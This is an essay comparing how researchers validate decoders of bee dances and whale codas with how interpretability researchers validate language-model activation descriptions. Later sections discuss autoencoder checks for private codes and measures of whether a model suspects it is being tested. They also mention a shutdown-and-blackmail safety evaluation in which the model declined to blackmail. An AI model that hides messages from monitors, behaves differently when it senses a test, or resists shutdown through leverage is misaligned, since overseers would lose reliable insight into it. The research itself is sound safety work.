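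Differences between bees may matter more than differences between calibrations. In the *Proceedings of the 2019 American Bee Research Conference*, Roger Schürch describes 859 dances by 85 bees. His calibration differed significantly from an earlier one, but individual bees varied so much that he considered the difference between the calibrations biologically irrelevant.

Dong, Lin and colleagues showed in *Social signal learning of the waggle dance in honey bees* that bees learn part of the dance, which biologists had long thought was entirely innate. They set up five colonies of only one-day-old bees, so the first dancers had nobody to learn from. These bees' dances were disorderly and indicated the wrong distances. Twenty days later, the same bees' angles had improved but their distances were still wrong, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023). These dancers could provide another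 misdirection test, in which recruits should fly to the wrong distance if they read the dances in the normal way.

*The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance* found that dancers with fewer followers indicate both direction and distance less precisely. A decoder tested only on dancers with many followers would therefore seem more accurate than it is for dances in general.

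### Why this evidence is stronger than most playback

Observers count only a few kinds of response to a vervet's eagle alarm, and many meanings could make a vervet look up. A bee's flight can vary continuously in direction and distance, so there are far more ways for a wrong decoder to predict it incorrectly.

Researchers can also create new messages. The elephant study had to use rumbles that elephants had given, whereas a robot can indicate a site that no bee has visited. Researchers can therefore distinguish codes that agree on all the existing recordings. For example, suppose a biologist has only watched dances at one time of day, when the sun's bearing was 150°. She could not tell whether a dance 40° clockwise from vertical means "40° clockwise from the sun" or "bearing 190°". If a robot repeats the dance when the sun has moved to 190°, recruits should fly on a bearing of 230° under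 the first code and 190° under the second.

Misdirecting recruits provides a further check, because the code then predicts a different place from where the food is. Gould's recruits and the tunnel dancers' recruits both went to the wrong place, and the code could explain the size or direction of their error. A decoder that predicts receivers' mistakes is hard to dismiss as a record of what usually accompanies the signal.

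### How a language model counts characters

Interpretability has a similar case in how language models predict line breaks. Some documents, such as old emails and source code, limit each line to a fixed number of characters. To predict when a line will break, a model must estimate the line's current length, the maximum length and whether the next word will fit. Its input contains none of this information explicitly.

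Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their own company, Anthropic, keeps count of the characters in a line. When they averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, mostly within six dimensions. A simple probe could predict the count from an early layer very accurately ($R^2=0.985$), which might wrongly suggest that the model stores it along a straight line.

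They then changed the count. In one prompt, the lines are up to 50 characters wide and the last one has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count, $c$:

$$h'=h-\mu_{42}+\mu_c$$

If the interpretation is right, the model should break the line when $c+10$ is more than 50 and write "aluminum" when $c$ is 40 or less. Gurnee and colleagues tried a range of counts, and changing only the six dimensions was enough to change the model's line-breaking. Editing a separate representation of how many characters were left also shifted the prediction. Removing the six dimensions did substantial damage only when the next symbol was a line break, so the edit was fairly specific.

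Like the mechanical bee, this intervention lets researchers insert a number of their choice and predict what the receiver will do with it. However, they ran the sweep on a single prompt, which is like using a single recording. A better test would vary the line width $k$ and the length of the next word $n$ over many prompts. The model should switch from writing the word to breaking the line at about

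$$c^*=k-n$$

Widening the lines from 50 to 60 characters should therefore move the switch from 40 to 50. The switch may be gradual, because more detailed probes of the count were typically off by about five characters. But across prompts, plotting the observed switching points against the predicted ones should give a slope close to 1.

The interpretation also led to correct predictions about the network's parts. Gurnee and colleagues found an attention head, a component that moves information between words, that compares the count with the line width. This head alone gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so they reasoned that the model must have other heads to tell such cases apart, and found them.

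### Misleading the counter

Gurnee and colleagues also misled the model by changing its input. They noticed that some counting heads attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of software changes. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, it distracted those heads and disrupted the prediction of a line break. As a control, they inserted 180 different pairs of characters. The line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79, usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that substantially disrupted this prediction were mostly related to code or separators, and pairs that distracted the heads more tended to disrupt it more.

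This resembles the tunnel experiment, in which an unusual environment distorted the dancer's measurement and the receivers acted on the distorted value. The bee result is more specific because the recruits overshot as the theory predicted, whereas disrupting a line break is a vaguer effect. A more graded prediction is that if the heads measure from "@@" instead of from the start of the line, moving "@@" five characters along should change the measured length by about five.

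Follow-up work has started to measure how many characters a model's line breaks are from the right place. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) did this for another model, trained in several ways. Training its activations to follow an idealised helix gave an average error of 7.3 characters, compared with 8.4 for an evenly spaced straight line, which modestly supports the idea that the curve helps. Training directly on line-breaking gave a lower error than either, at 4.6 characters. Removing the helix's dimensions had little effect at line widths in the study's normal range and increased the error only for wider lines, so the model may have other ways to place breaks in shorter lines.

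Word labels can miss this kind of structure. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated parts of the analysis on openly available models and found that automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features often missed the features' role in counting. Some features are most active in the middle of a range of positions, which a description based on the words in the text would probably miss.

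### Graded predictions for steering

A typical steering demonstration makes a much weaker prediction. If a researcher adds a "refusal" vector and the model refuses more often, the result fits the label "refusal" but may also fit "caution", "suspicion of the user" or "short answers". The strength of the vector has no natural unit, so she usually can't say in advance what doubling it should do beyond "more refusal". After seeing the outputs, she can also choose the strength that gave the best result.

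She could calibrate the vector first, as bee researchers do with feeders at known distances. For the label "this model suspects a test", she could collect ordinary prompts that people rate as 20%, 50% or 80% likely to be tests, and record the average activation and the model's behaviour at each level. Suppose the model adds a safety warning to 10%, 25% and 45% of its answers at these levels. If she then sets the activation to its 80% level on new prompts from the 20% group, the share of answers with warnings should rise from 10% to about 45%. A rise to only 12% would suggest that the activation has little to do with the behaviour, and a rise to 90% would suggest that the edit has effects that ordinary suspicion does not.

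## Translators judged by their own output

Bee researchers could check their decoder against where the bees flew. A program that translated sperm whale clicks into English would be harder to check, because nobody knows what a whale should do after hearing a message like "We only surfaced ten breaths ago". Researchers could instead judge the program by its English alone. Interpretability researchers do something similar with natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into text and then try to rebuild the activation from that text.

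### When translation without a dictionary is possible

Programs can learn to translate between English and French from separate collections of text in each language, with few or no translated examples. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues asked when this might also work for whales. All of them work with Project CETI, which studies sperm whale communication.

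They first had to define a correct translation. They imagined a mermaid fluent in English and whale, and measured a translator's error as the share of whale messages that it translates differently from her:

$$\mathrm{err}(f)=\Pr_x\left[f(x)\neq f_\star(x)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the translator, $f_\star$ is the mermaid's translation and $x$ is a message drawn at random. She might write "something about echolocation" where English has no suitable words.

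No one understands the animals' signals well enough to check a translation, so the method judges translators by how plausible their output is. For example, a language model assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" more than 1,000 times the probability of "The calf nursed from its father". The method tries many candidate translators on the same recordings and keeps the one whose translations are most plausible overall.

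Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences about which animals eat which: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". Suppose an English speaker knows that sharks eat sharks and salmon, and that salmon eat herring. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, so it should mean "shark". That makes "eog" salmon and "bennog" herring.

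In the mathematical version, a translator has to match $r$ source words to the right ones among $n$ English nouns, using a web of such facts. With at least 99% probability, the error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\frac{\log n}{\alpha\,d}+\sqrt{\frac{r}{m}\,\log n}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of source sentences, $d$ is the average number of facts about each noun, and $\alpha$ is the agreement between the two webs of facts, with 1 for complete agreement. More recordings shrink only the second term. The first term reflects ambiguities that remain even with unlimited data.

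Suppose the only facts are that sharks eat cod and mackerel, and that cod and mackerel both eat shrimp. A translator that swaps "cod" and "mackerel" turns every true sentence into another true sentence, so no number of recordings can reveal the mistake. Detecting it would require a fact that distinguishes the two fish. On this theory, richer communication systems are therefore easier to translate, and experiments on small synthetic languages supported this.

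The theory assumes that the mermaid's translation is among the candidates and that whales' messages overlap enough with what seems plausible in English. Nobody can check either assumption for whales yet. The theory also gives no way to test a particular translator.

### The shuffle test

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, propose such a test, which they call ShufflEval. It has four steps:

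1. Divide a recorded exchange into turns, according to which animal is calling.
2. Translate each turn separately, without giving the translator the others.
3. Show a language model the translated turns in their original order and in a shuffled order, and ask which reads more naturally.
4. Repeat this with other shuffles. The score is the share of comparisons that the original order wins.

The judge sees each pair twice, with the positions swapped, because language models sometimes favour whichever text comes first. For $k$ turns $t_1,\dots,t_k$ there are $k!-1$ shuffled orders $\pi$, and the full score is

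$$S=\frac{1}{k!-1}\sum_{\pi}\mathbf{1}\left[\,t_1\cdots t_k \text{ reads better than } t_{\pi(1)}\cdots t_{\pi(k)}\right]$$

Four turns can be arranged in 23 other orders. If the judge prefers the original to 20 of them, the score is $20/23\approx 0.87$. In practice, Paradise and colleagues sampled ten shuffles for each text.

Translating the turns separately is essential because a language model that cannot translate a conversation may invent a fluent one, which would also make sense in order. If the model receives one turn at a time, it has to invent each turn without access to the others. Suppose it ignores the sounds and picks each turn at random from a large stock of whale-like remarks. The "original" order is then as likely to arise as any shuffle of it. On average, no judge can prefer it more than half the time, so the expected score is 0.5.

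Paradise and colleagues give an example of how convincing an invented translation can be. They asked language models to translate a Wikipedia article about a railway line in the city of Patna, written in Santali, a language of eastern India. GPT-3.5 produced an essay on wild animals and GPT-4 one on the Sarna religion. Only GPT-5 wrote about the railway. When GPT-3.5 translated the article paragraph by paragraph, it wrote about forest fires, a rebellion against the British, and a thirsty crow that drops stones into a pot, topics so unconnected that shuffling the paragraphs would make little difference.

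A good translator can also score 0.5. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that repeatedly call "I'm here. Where are you?", with an occasional "I'm hungry". A perfect translation would make equal sense in almost any order. The researchers accept that the test may be inadequate for rudimentary animal signals and suggest adding observations such as location, temperature or feeding. A score of 0.5 therefore counts against a translator only if there is independent reason to think the order of the turns matters.

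### Trials on human and invented languages

Paradise and colleagues used languages with known translations to test whether the score tracks accuracy. They took ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages with little available text, including Lao, Yakut and Sanskrit, and had 15 language models translate them paragraph by paragraph. GPT-5 judged the order of the paragraphs. GPT-4 separately compared each translation with the English version of the article and gave it a mark out of 100.

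They also had GPT-5 invent ten languages for alien species, to imitate the gap between human and animal communication. The speakers of one language exchange pulses of light as detachable thoughts. The translators received a long description of each language and its speakers, and translated one sentence at a time.

The table gives the correlations between the shuffle score and the mark for accuracy, after averaging by translator or by language.

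| Texts | Across translators | Across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Invented languages | 0.78 | 0.94 |

For individual Wikipedia articles and translators, the correlation was only 0.54. Part of the difference is noise, since the English articles are not exact translations and each score used only ten shuffles. The ten comparisons for a text aren't independent, because they share the same original order, so a whale study's sample size should be the number of whole conversations, not the number of comparisons.

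The high correlations across translators are weaker evidence than they look. Newer language models tend to be better at most things, so two quite different measures could rank these 15 models similarly. In the trial on invented languages, GPT-5 also wrote the languages, texts and reference translations, and judged the order. The results still support using the score to detect ordinary failures, such as omissions and inventions, but none of the translators was built to be consistently wrong.

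### A translation that is wrong throughout

In another imagined exchange from Paradise and colleagues, a whale calf asks its mother to go for a dive. She objects that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, the calf replies that it was fifty, and she agrees to go in ten more. If a translator always wrote "nap" for "dive" and "woke" for "surfaced", the calf would ask for a nap and the mother would object that they woke only ten breaths ago. Each turn would still answer the last one, so the score would be about the same.

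A consistently wrong translation can therefore pass ShufflEval if it preserves the structure of a conversation. The theory of Goldwasser and colleagues suggests that such translations become rarer as the language gets richer. If "dive" were mistranslated as "nap", for example, "nap" would have to make sense in every conversation that mentions diving, including those about depth and squid. But their method scores how plausible the whole translation is, while ShufflEval scores only how much better the true order is than other orders. "Let's nap down to 800 metres" is absurd, but it could still clearly belong before "That's too deep".

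Paradise and colleagues mention another way to pass. If each turn began with a number, a translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly, though they point out that anyone reading the output would notice. Loudness would be a less visible cue, and so more troublesome. If whales tend to swim away from the microphone during an exchange, a translator could turn loud calls into greetings and faint ones into farewells, and its output would be in a sensible order although it used nothing but loudness. The fruit bat researchers' control would help here. It would mean running the translator on the background sound alone, and on calls adjusted to equal loudness, to see whether the score falls to 0.5.

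Paradise and colleagues hope that tests like theirs will reduce the need for playback, which can harm animals. In one experiment they cite, song sparrows that kept hearing predators produced 40% fewer offspring. They also prove that if one observation costs 1/2,400 as much as one playback experiment, a researcher could spend a quarter as much on observations as on experiments and still find a translator whose average loss is within about 0.05 of that of the best one found through experiments. Loss is a score for how badly a translation fits, and the proof assumes that researchers already have a suitable one. If they use the shuffle score as the loss, "nap" and "dive" have nearly the same loss, and more observations of the same kind won't separate them. Playing the call and watching whether the whales dive or rest might separate them.

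### Turning activations into English and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, judge a translation by reversing it. Their *verbalizer* is a copy of the language model under study, adapted to take an activation in place of a word and describe it in four or five short passages. Their *reconstructor* is a copy of the model's earlier layers, which reads the description and produces an activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation $h$ and the rebuilt one $\hat h$. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

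$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Training was unstable when both parts started as plain copies of the model, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read the text leading up to each activation and describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. They first trained both parts on these descriptions, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that helped the reconstructor, with a penalty for straying too far from its initial style.

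Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. They looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. FVE fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. It isn't evidence that the descriptions are true, because a false description stays false when it is reworded or translated.

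Many of the claims were false. One description said that a text mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a Korean royal chronicle. The text was about Korean historical records but did not mention this one. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and test any important conclusion by another method.

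### Rabbits, mice and rewards

One of those other methods is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit, and the model then ended the couplet with "rabbit".

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and steered the model with the difference. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the steering worked only about half the time. Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on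 Opus 4.6, but it worked on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

Since the edited text contained "mouse", the steering may just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. But the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers did not see it when they tried the public version.

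Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such edits show a causal connection between the state and the choice. They deny that this makes the state a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output, could respond to the edits in the same way.

Their main objection is that a description can get a good reconstruction score by identifying an activation, whether or not it correctly explains what the activation does. For example, a description might say that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, replacing the second half with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would not lower the score unless the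 new wording happened to change the reconstruction.

This is the same weakness as in the whale's nap example, and it is a sound objection to treating FVE as a measure of truth. However, Šekrst and Geld did no experiments, so they do not show how often false explanations occur. The verbalizer and reconstructor start as language models that connect words with their usual subjects, which should make some mistranslations much less likely than others.

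### Checking for suspicion of a test

The label "this model suspects a test" is hard to verify because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. One Anthropic safety test presented Claude Opus 4.6 with an engineer who was about to shut it down and whose secret it could use to blackmail him. The model did not blackmail him. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the verbalizer produced "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

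Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such descriptions by comparing inputs that should arouse different levels of suspicion. They sampled 50 words from each response and counted the response as suspicious if the description of any of those words mentioned a test. The rate was 4% for transcripts of ordinary programming sessions and above 5% for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of a test moved the rate in the expected direction. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same for all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

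Šekrst and Geld point out that all three results would also be expected if the verbalizer detected artificial prompts or exam formatting. The examples support their concern. One description counted as suspicious was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which names a well-known set of science questions. The rewritten version of a GPQA question drops the lettered options and opens with "Hey, I ran an NMR", which makes it more realistic but also removes the exam format. The steering vector came from prompts that announced a test, so the verbalizer may just have been describing what the researchers had added.

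The measure also missed plain signs of suspicion. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the model's own written reasoning did, partly because 50 words are a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend it only for comparisons, not for estimating how strongly a model suspects a test. It looks useful for comparing prompts, but their conclusion that the method detects awareness of being evaluated goes further than their evidence.

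### Starting from false descriptions

If reconstruction favoured true descriptions strongly enough, it should correct a verbalizer that starts with false ones. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters used Anthropic's published code and changed only the descriptions that Claude wrote for the start of training.

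In the mildest version, every description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into each description, only 0.6% of the verbalizer's descriptions still mentioned the city after 200 steps. Text that is long-winded or doesn't vary with the activation wastes space that other words could use.

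In the harshest version, Claude had to make every statement false. The table compares the results with those of normal training. "Plausible" means true of the text the model was reading, as judged by another Claude model.

| Start of training | Final FVE | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

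The version with the false start reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning barely improved those claims and made the normal version's claims worse.

A few correct words probably explain most of this result. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. A version trained only on the last paragraph of each description, which usually concerns the final word, reached 0.67. For a text on strength training that broke off at "exer", both verbalizers quoted "exer" and mentioned exercise routines, but the one that started from false descriptions called the text a description of a book. The false claims may also have followed regular patterns that the reconstructor could learn, such as "nap" for "dive".

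The experiment used one small, older model and 20,000 documents instead of Anthropic's 100,000. Even the normal version was wrong more than nine times in ten, so neither version was a good translator. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more true claims, as the figures for themes and details show, and false starts might matter less at that scale. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than either Qwen version's. Scores for different models aren't strictly comparable, but this result gives no reason to treat a high FVE as a sign of truth.

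After a reader's question, one of the experimenters trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 pieces of the text instead of describing it. It scored 0.67, and the passages it invented often had the right gist or tone. This was a quick test, but in it another very different kind of text scored nearly the same.

### Later tests by other groups

Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders in the normal way on Qwen2.5-7B and two other open models, without repeating the false start. As reconstruction improved, the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects rose. The correlation between FVE and an index of these faults was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 in the three models. These correlations should be read with caution, because any two things that increase during training will be correlated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude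 models.

The descriptions also became more useful. Lek and colleagues gave them to a separate language model, which could not see the original text, and asked it questions. They made the test hard by pairing similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". If $p(y\mid z)$ is the probability that the reader gives to the right answer $y$ after reading description $z$, the separation is

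$$\log\frac{p(y\mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y\mid z_{\text{mismatched}})}$$

A description that says only that somebody lent a book scores zero. The average score rose from 0.6–1.1 at the start to 1.2–2.4 after a few hundred training steps. Most of this came from mismatched descriptions misleading the reader. Late in training, the right description improved the score by 0.31 to 0.49 over no description, which is like raising the probability of the correct answer from 50% to between 68% and 82%. So the descriptions carry specific information about the activation, even though most of their claims are unsupported.

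Lek and colleagues also changed the reward. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. This rewards a description for ruling out wrong possibilities even when it doesn't improve the best single guess. The share of unsupported claims fell from 78–84% to 61–73% and the descriptions were about as useful, but the reward still does not require claims to be true.

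*Train the Model, Not the Reader* tests claims one at a time by replacing each with a false alternative. In a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, the reconstruction depended noticeably on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because the test often missed content known to be present. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when the researcher masked the content words, which suggests it relied on the gist.

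The paper's other check replaces the reconstructor with one that was not trained on the verbalizer's output. In the toy autoencoders that had developed private codes, the new reconstructor made little use of the false wording but still used the true claims. This is a good test of whether a code is private to one verbalizer and its reconstructor, but it would not expose a mistake that both reconstructors had learned from the same misleading starting descriptions.

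*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses evidence from outside the autoencoder. It turns explanations of a model's behaviour into predictions about what would happen if the prompt changed. One prediction is that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" will change how often the model misstates the function's range. A prediction counts as true if the edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change is at most 15. An explanation that only identifies an activation would help little with such predictions.

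Internal consistency tests can therefore reject some bad translators. A whale translator that scores 0.5 on conversations where order should matter is probably hallucinating, and an autoencoder whose FVE drops sharply after paraphrasing is probably using a code that depends on exact wording. But a high score doesn't show that a translator is good, because many wrong translations could also score well.

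### A shuffle test for activations

Researchers could adapt the shuffle test to activation descriptions, though none of these papers tries it. The test would be too easy if a judge only had to decide whether descriptions of the activations at ten successive words make more sense in order than shuffled. The descriptions often quote the latest words of the text, so the judge could follow the quotations, much as it could follow numbered turns. Shuffling the passages within a single description would be no better, because their order hardly affects its meaning.

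A better version would shuffle descriptions between activations and compare them with what the model does next. Researchers could write a few hundred opening lines for couplets, each line ending in "grab it", describe the activation at the end of each line, and let the model finish the couplet. They would delete any part of the descriptions that quotes or summarises the opening line. A judge would then match two descriptions to two endings. If the descriptions were invented without regard to the activations, the judge would be right 50% of the time on average.

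The test needs another comparison, because a carrot in the opening line already suggests a rabbit in the ending. Another language model should read only the opening line and guess the ending, and the judge should try to match those guesses too. If the judge matches the verbalizer's descriptions no more accurately than the guesses, the descriptions may contain nothing about the model's plan beyond what can be guessed from the opening line.

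The endings would expose some consistent mistranslations that the order of turns would not. A verbalizer that wrote "mouse" whenever the model planned "rabbit" would score badly. But the descriptions "suspects a test" and "notices exam formatting" would match the same behaviour on most existing evaluations. To tell them apart, researchers would need tests that look like casual messages, and exam questions from real students who want help with their homework.

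## Tests on systems whose answer is already known

Researchers first tried the shuffle test on human languages because people can check those translations. Others ran clustering programs on toddlers' sounds for a similar reason. Both groups were *calibrating* a method, which means measuring how well it does where the right answer is known in order to judge how far to trust it where nobody knows the answer.

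A good calibration includes cases with nothing to find. A decoder that reports a conversation in every recording will detect every real conversation, so it would look perfect if researchers counted only its successes. Researchers need to know both how often a decoder detects a pattern they planted and how often it reports one that isn't there.

### Simulated whales that ignore each other

Researchers often compare sperm whales' exchanges of codas to conversation. *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates* (Cordivari, 2026) tested that comparison on recordings published by another team. That team defined turn-taking as one whale beginning a coda within two seconds after another had finished, and 13.6% of 1,125 successive pairs of codas met this definition.

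To interpret that figure, Cordivari estimated how often whales that ignored each other would seem to take turns. Shuffling the gaps between each whale's own codas gave 23.4%. The real whales took turns less often than this, by about seven standard deviations ($z=-6.97$), and were below the expected rate in 11 of the 12 recording sessions. They overlapped more often than expected, and when they didn't overlap, they tended to wait longer than two seconds.

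Cordivari then calibrated the test on artificial data in which no whale influenced another, so the correct value of $z$ was about 0. The shuffling method gave −0.19 on average. Two other ways of scrambling the data gave −4.43 and −2.97, which would have been strong evidence for an effect that did not exist. When Cordivari added artificial whales that did respond to others, $z$ rose from −7.04 to +12.75, so the shuffling method could detect turn-taking.

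The artificial data left open whether the result from the real recordings was due to the time sound takes to travel between whales. Cordivari notes that a constant delay of one second could account for it, so the conclusion depends on the whales having been within about 750 metres of each other on average.

### A network that imitates sperm whales

Cordivari tested a claim that somebody had already made. Beguš, Leban and Gero (2026), in *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference*, wanted to find new properties of codas worth testing. They used a system of three neural networks, trained on 2,209 recorded codas of the five most common types, all with four or five clicks:

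- The generator turns 100 numbers into a sound. Five of the numbers form a code, and the other 95 are random noise.
- The discriminator tries to distinguish the generator's sounds from real codas.
- A third network receives only the generated sound and tries to work out the code.

Training rewards the generator for making sounds that pass as real and that let the third network recover the code. Beguš and colleagues argue that, because the code has only five numbers, the generator should use them for the properties that matter most in making convincing codas.

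The code numbers were always 0 or 1 during training. Afterwards, the researchers raised one at a time to as much as 12.5, kept the other four at zero, and generated sounds from the same 2,500 sets of random noise at each setting. For a property $Y$, such as the number of clicks, the effect of changing a code number from $t_0$ to $t$ is

$$\tau(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[Y_i(t)-Y_i(t_0)\big]$$

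where $N$ is 2,500 and $Y_i(t)$ is the value for noise set $i$. If the sounds averaged five clicks at the lower setting and eight at the higher one, the effect would be three clicks. The extreme values were necessary because, within the normal range, each code number affected several properties at once. Further out, most of these effects levelled off and one usually dominated.

One code number controlled how many clicks a coda had, how closely spaced they were and how regular their timing was. Another controlled the clicks' average frequency, and a third controlled how much that frequency varied from click to click. Biologists already classified codas by the number and timing of clicks, but the two frequency properties were new candidates.

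The generator also produced codas with more than five clicks, although its training data contained none. The clicks in these codas were closer together and more regular, as they are in long codas from real whales. This provided a modest check within the whale data, because the researchers could compare the output with facts they had left out of training. When they trained another system with six code numbers, the number of clicks again depended mainly on one of them.

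The method has two practical limits. The sounds become noisier at extreme settings, which makes clicks harder to count, and researchers can detect only the properties they think to measure.

### What the test on speech supports

Earlier studies had trained the same kind of system on human speech. It learned to link code values with words and single code numbers with parts of words, and the sounds it produced followed some known linguistic rules. These results show that the method can find meaningful patterns in raw audio without labels.

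These tests are much less informative about false positives. Recordings of speech also differ in the speaker's sex, loudness and distance from the microphone. Training rewards any variation that the third network can easily recognise, so the generator could use a code number for the speaker's sex. Someone who knows English would see that the speaker's sex doesn't change which word was spoken, but nobody can yet make that judgement for whales.

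A fuller calibration would count how often the system finds properties that are not part of the message. Suppose researchers trained it on many collections of speech and found 50 code numbers with a clear effect on the sound, of which 30 affected the identity of the word and 20 affected only the voice or the recording. If codas resemble speech in this respect, a new property that the system found in them would have about a 60% chance of being part of the whales' message.

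Zebra finch calls might be better than speech for calibration. The finches at the automatic feeder have shown which calls they treat as similar, so researchers could train the system on finch calls and check whether its code matches the birds' categories. This would test the method on calls that people did not invent and do not use.

Rediscovering the number and timing of clicks is weaker support for the method than it seems. The training set consisted of five coda types that biologists had defined by exactly these properties, so the properties were bound to be prominent in the data. Beguš and colleagues say that their causal claims apply inside the model and not to whales. The two frequency properties remain hypotheses until someone tests whether whales respond to them.

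### The dispute over whale vowels

The team followed up its clue in real recordings in *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas* (Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues, 2025), which appeared before the journal version of the network paper. They analysed 1,214 codas from whales wearing recording tags and found two types. "A-codas" had one formant below 10,000 hertz, at about 5,800 hertz, while "i-codas" had two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 hertz. The names come from an analogy with human vowels, whose formants are closer together in "a" than in "i".

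In about 78% of codas, every click was the same type. Beguš and colleagues argue that an external cause would have mixed the types within a coda. This argument is not very convincing, because a coda lasts less than two seconds. The whale's depth, position and level of excitement hardly change in that time, so any of them could give all the clicks in a coda the same sound.

Their other evidence is stronger. The clicks' frequency correlated with depth ($r=0.59$), but both types occurred at various depths. During a single dive, one whale produced a coda with falling frequencies and then one with rising frequencies, which depth alone would not explain. When two whales wore tags at the same time, their recordings of the same codas matched almost completely, so the recorder's position seems to matter little.

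Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* reported sharp criticism from other marine biologists. Luke Rendell pointed out that each click is several pulses in quick succession, which can create ripples in a recording that resemble the reported pattern. Beguš replied that his team had found the same pattern in other laboratories' recordings, made with different equipment, but had not yet published that result. Stephanie King suspected that the pattern reflects arousal, and Shane Gero, a co-author, agreed that it might. Denise Herzing, who studies dolphins, objected to the word "vowel" because readers may take it to imply human-like language, though she thought the pattern was well worth exploring.

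The network study can't resolve Rendell's objection. The generator learned from recordings, so it would have learned to reproduce a recording artefact as readily as a sound whales make on purpose.

Later work makes random measurement error a less likely explanation. In *The Phonology Of Sperm Whale Coda Vowels*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues (2026) found that a-codas were generally longer than i-codas and that i-codas came in short and long versions. When a click at the edge of a coda differed in type from the rest, it often matched the neighbouring coda, much as human speech sounds blend into their neighbours. Arousal could still explain some of this, since an excited whale might change the length and sound of its codas together. Beguš told Scientific American that "we don't know for certain whether they carry meaning" (*Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*).

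*Rhythm of the Deep* (Sinha and Chavan, 2026), a separate analysis of 1,952 codas from a public collection, also found differences in sound that timing did not capture. However, Sinha and Chavan caution that their groups of clicks are computational labels and that nobody has verified that whales perceive them.

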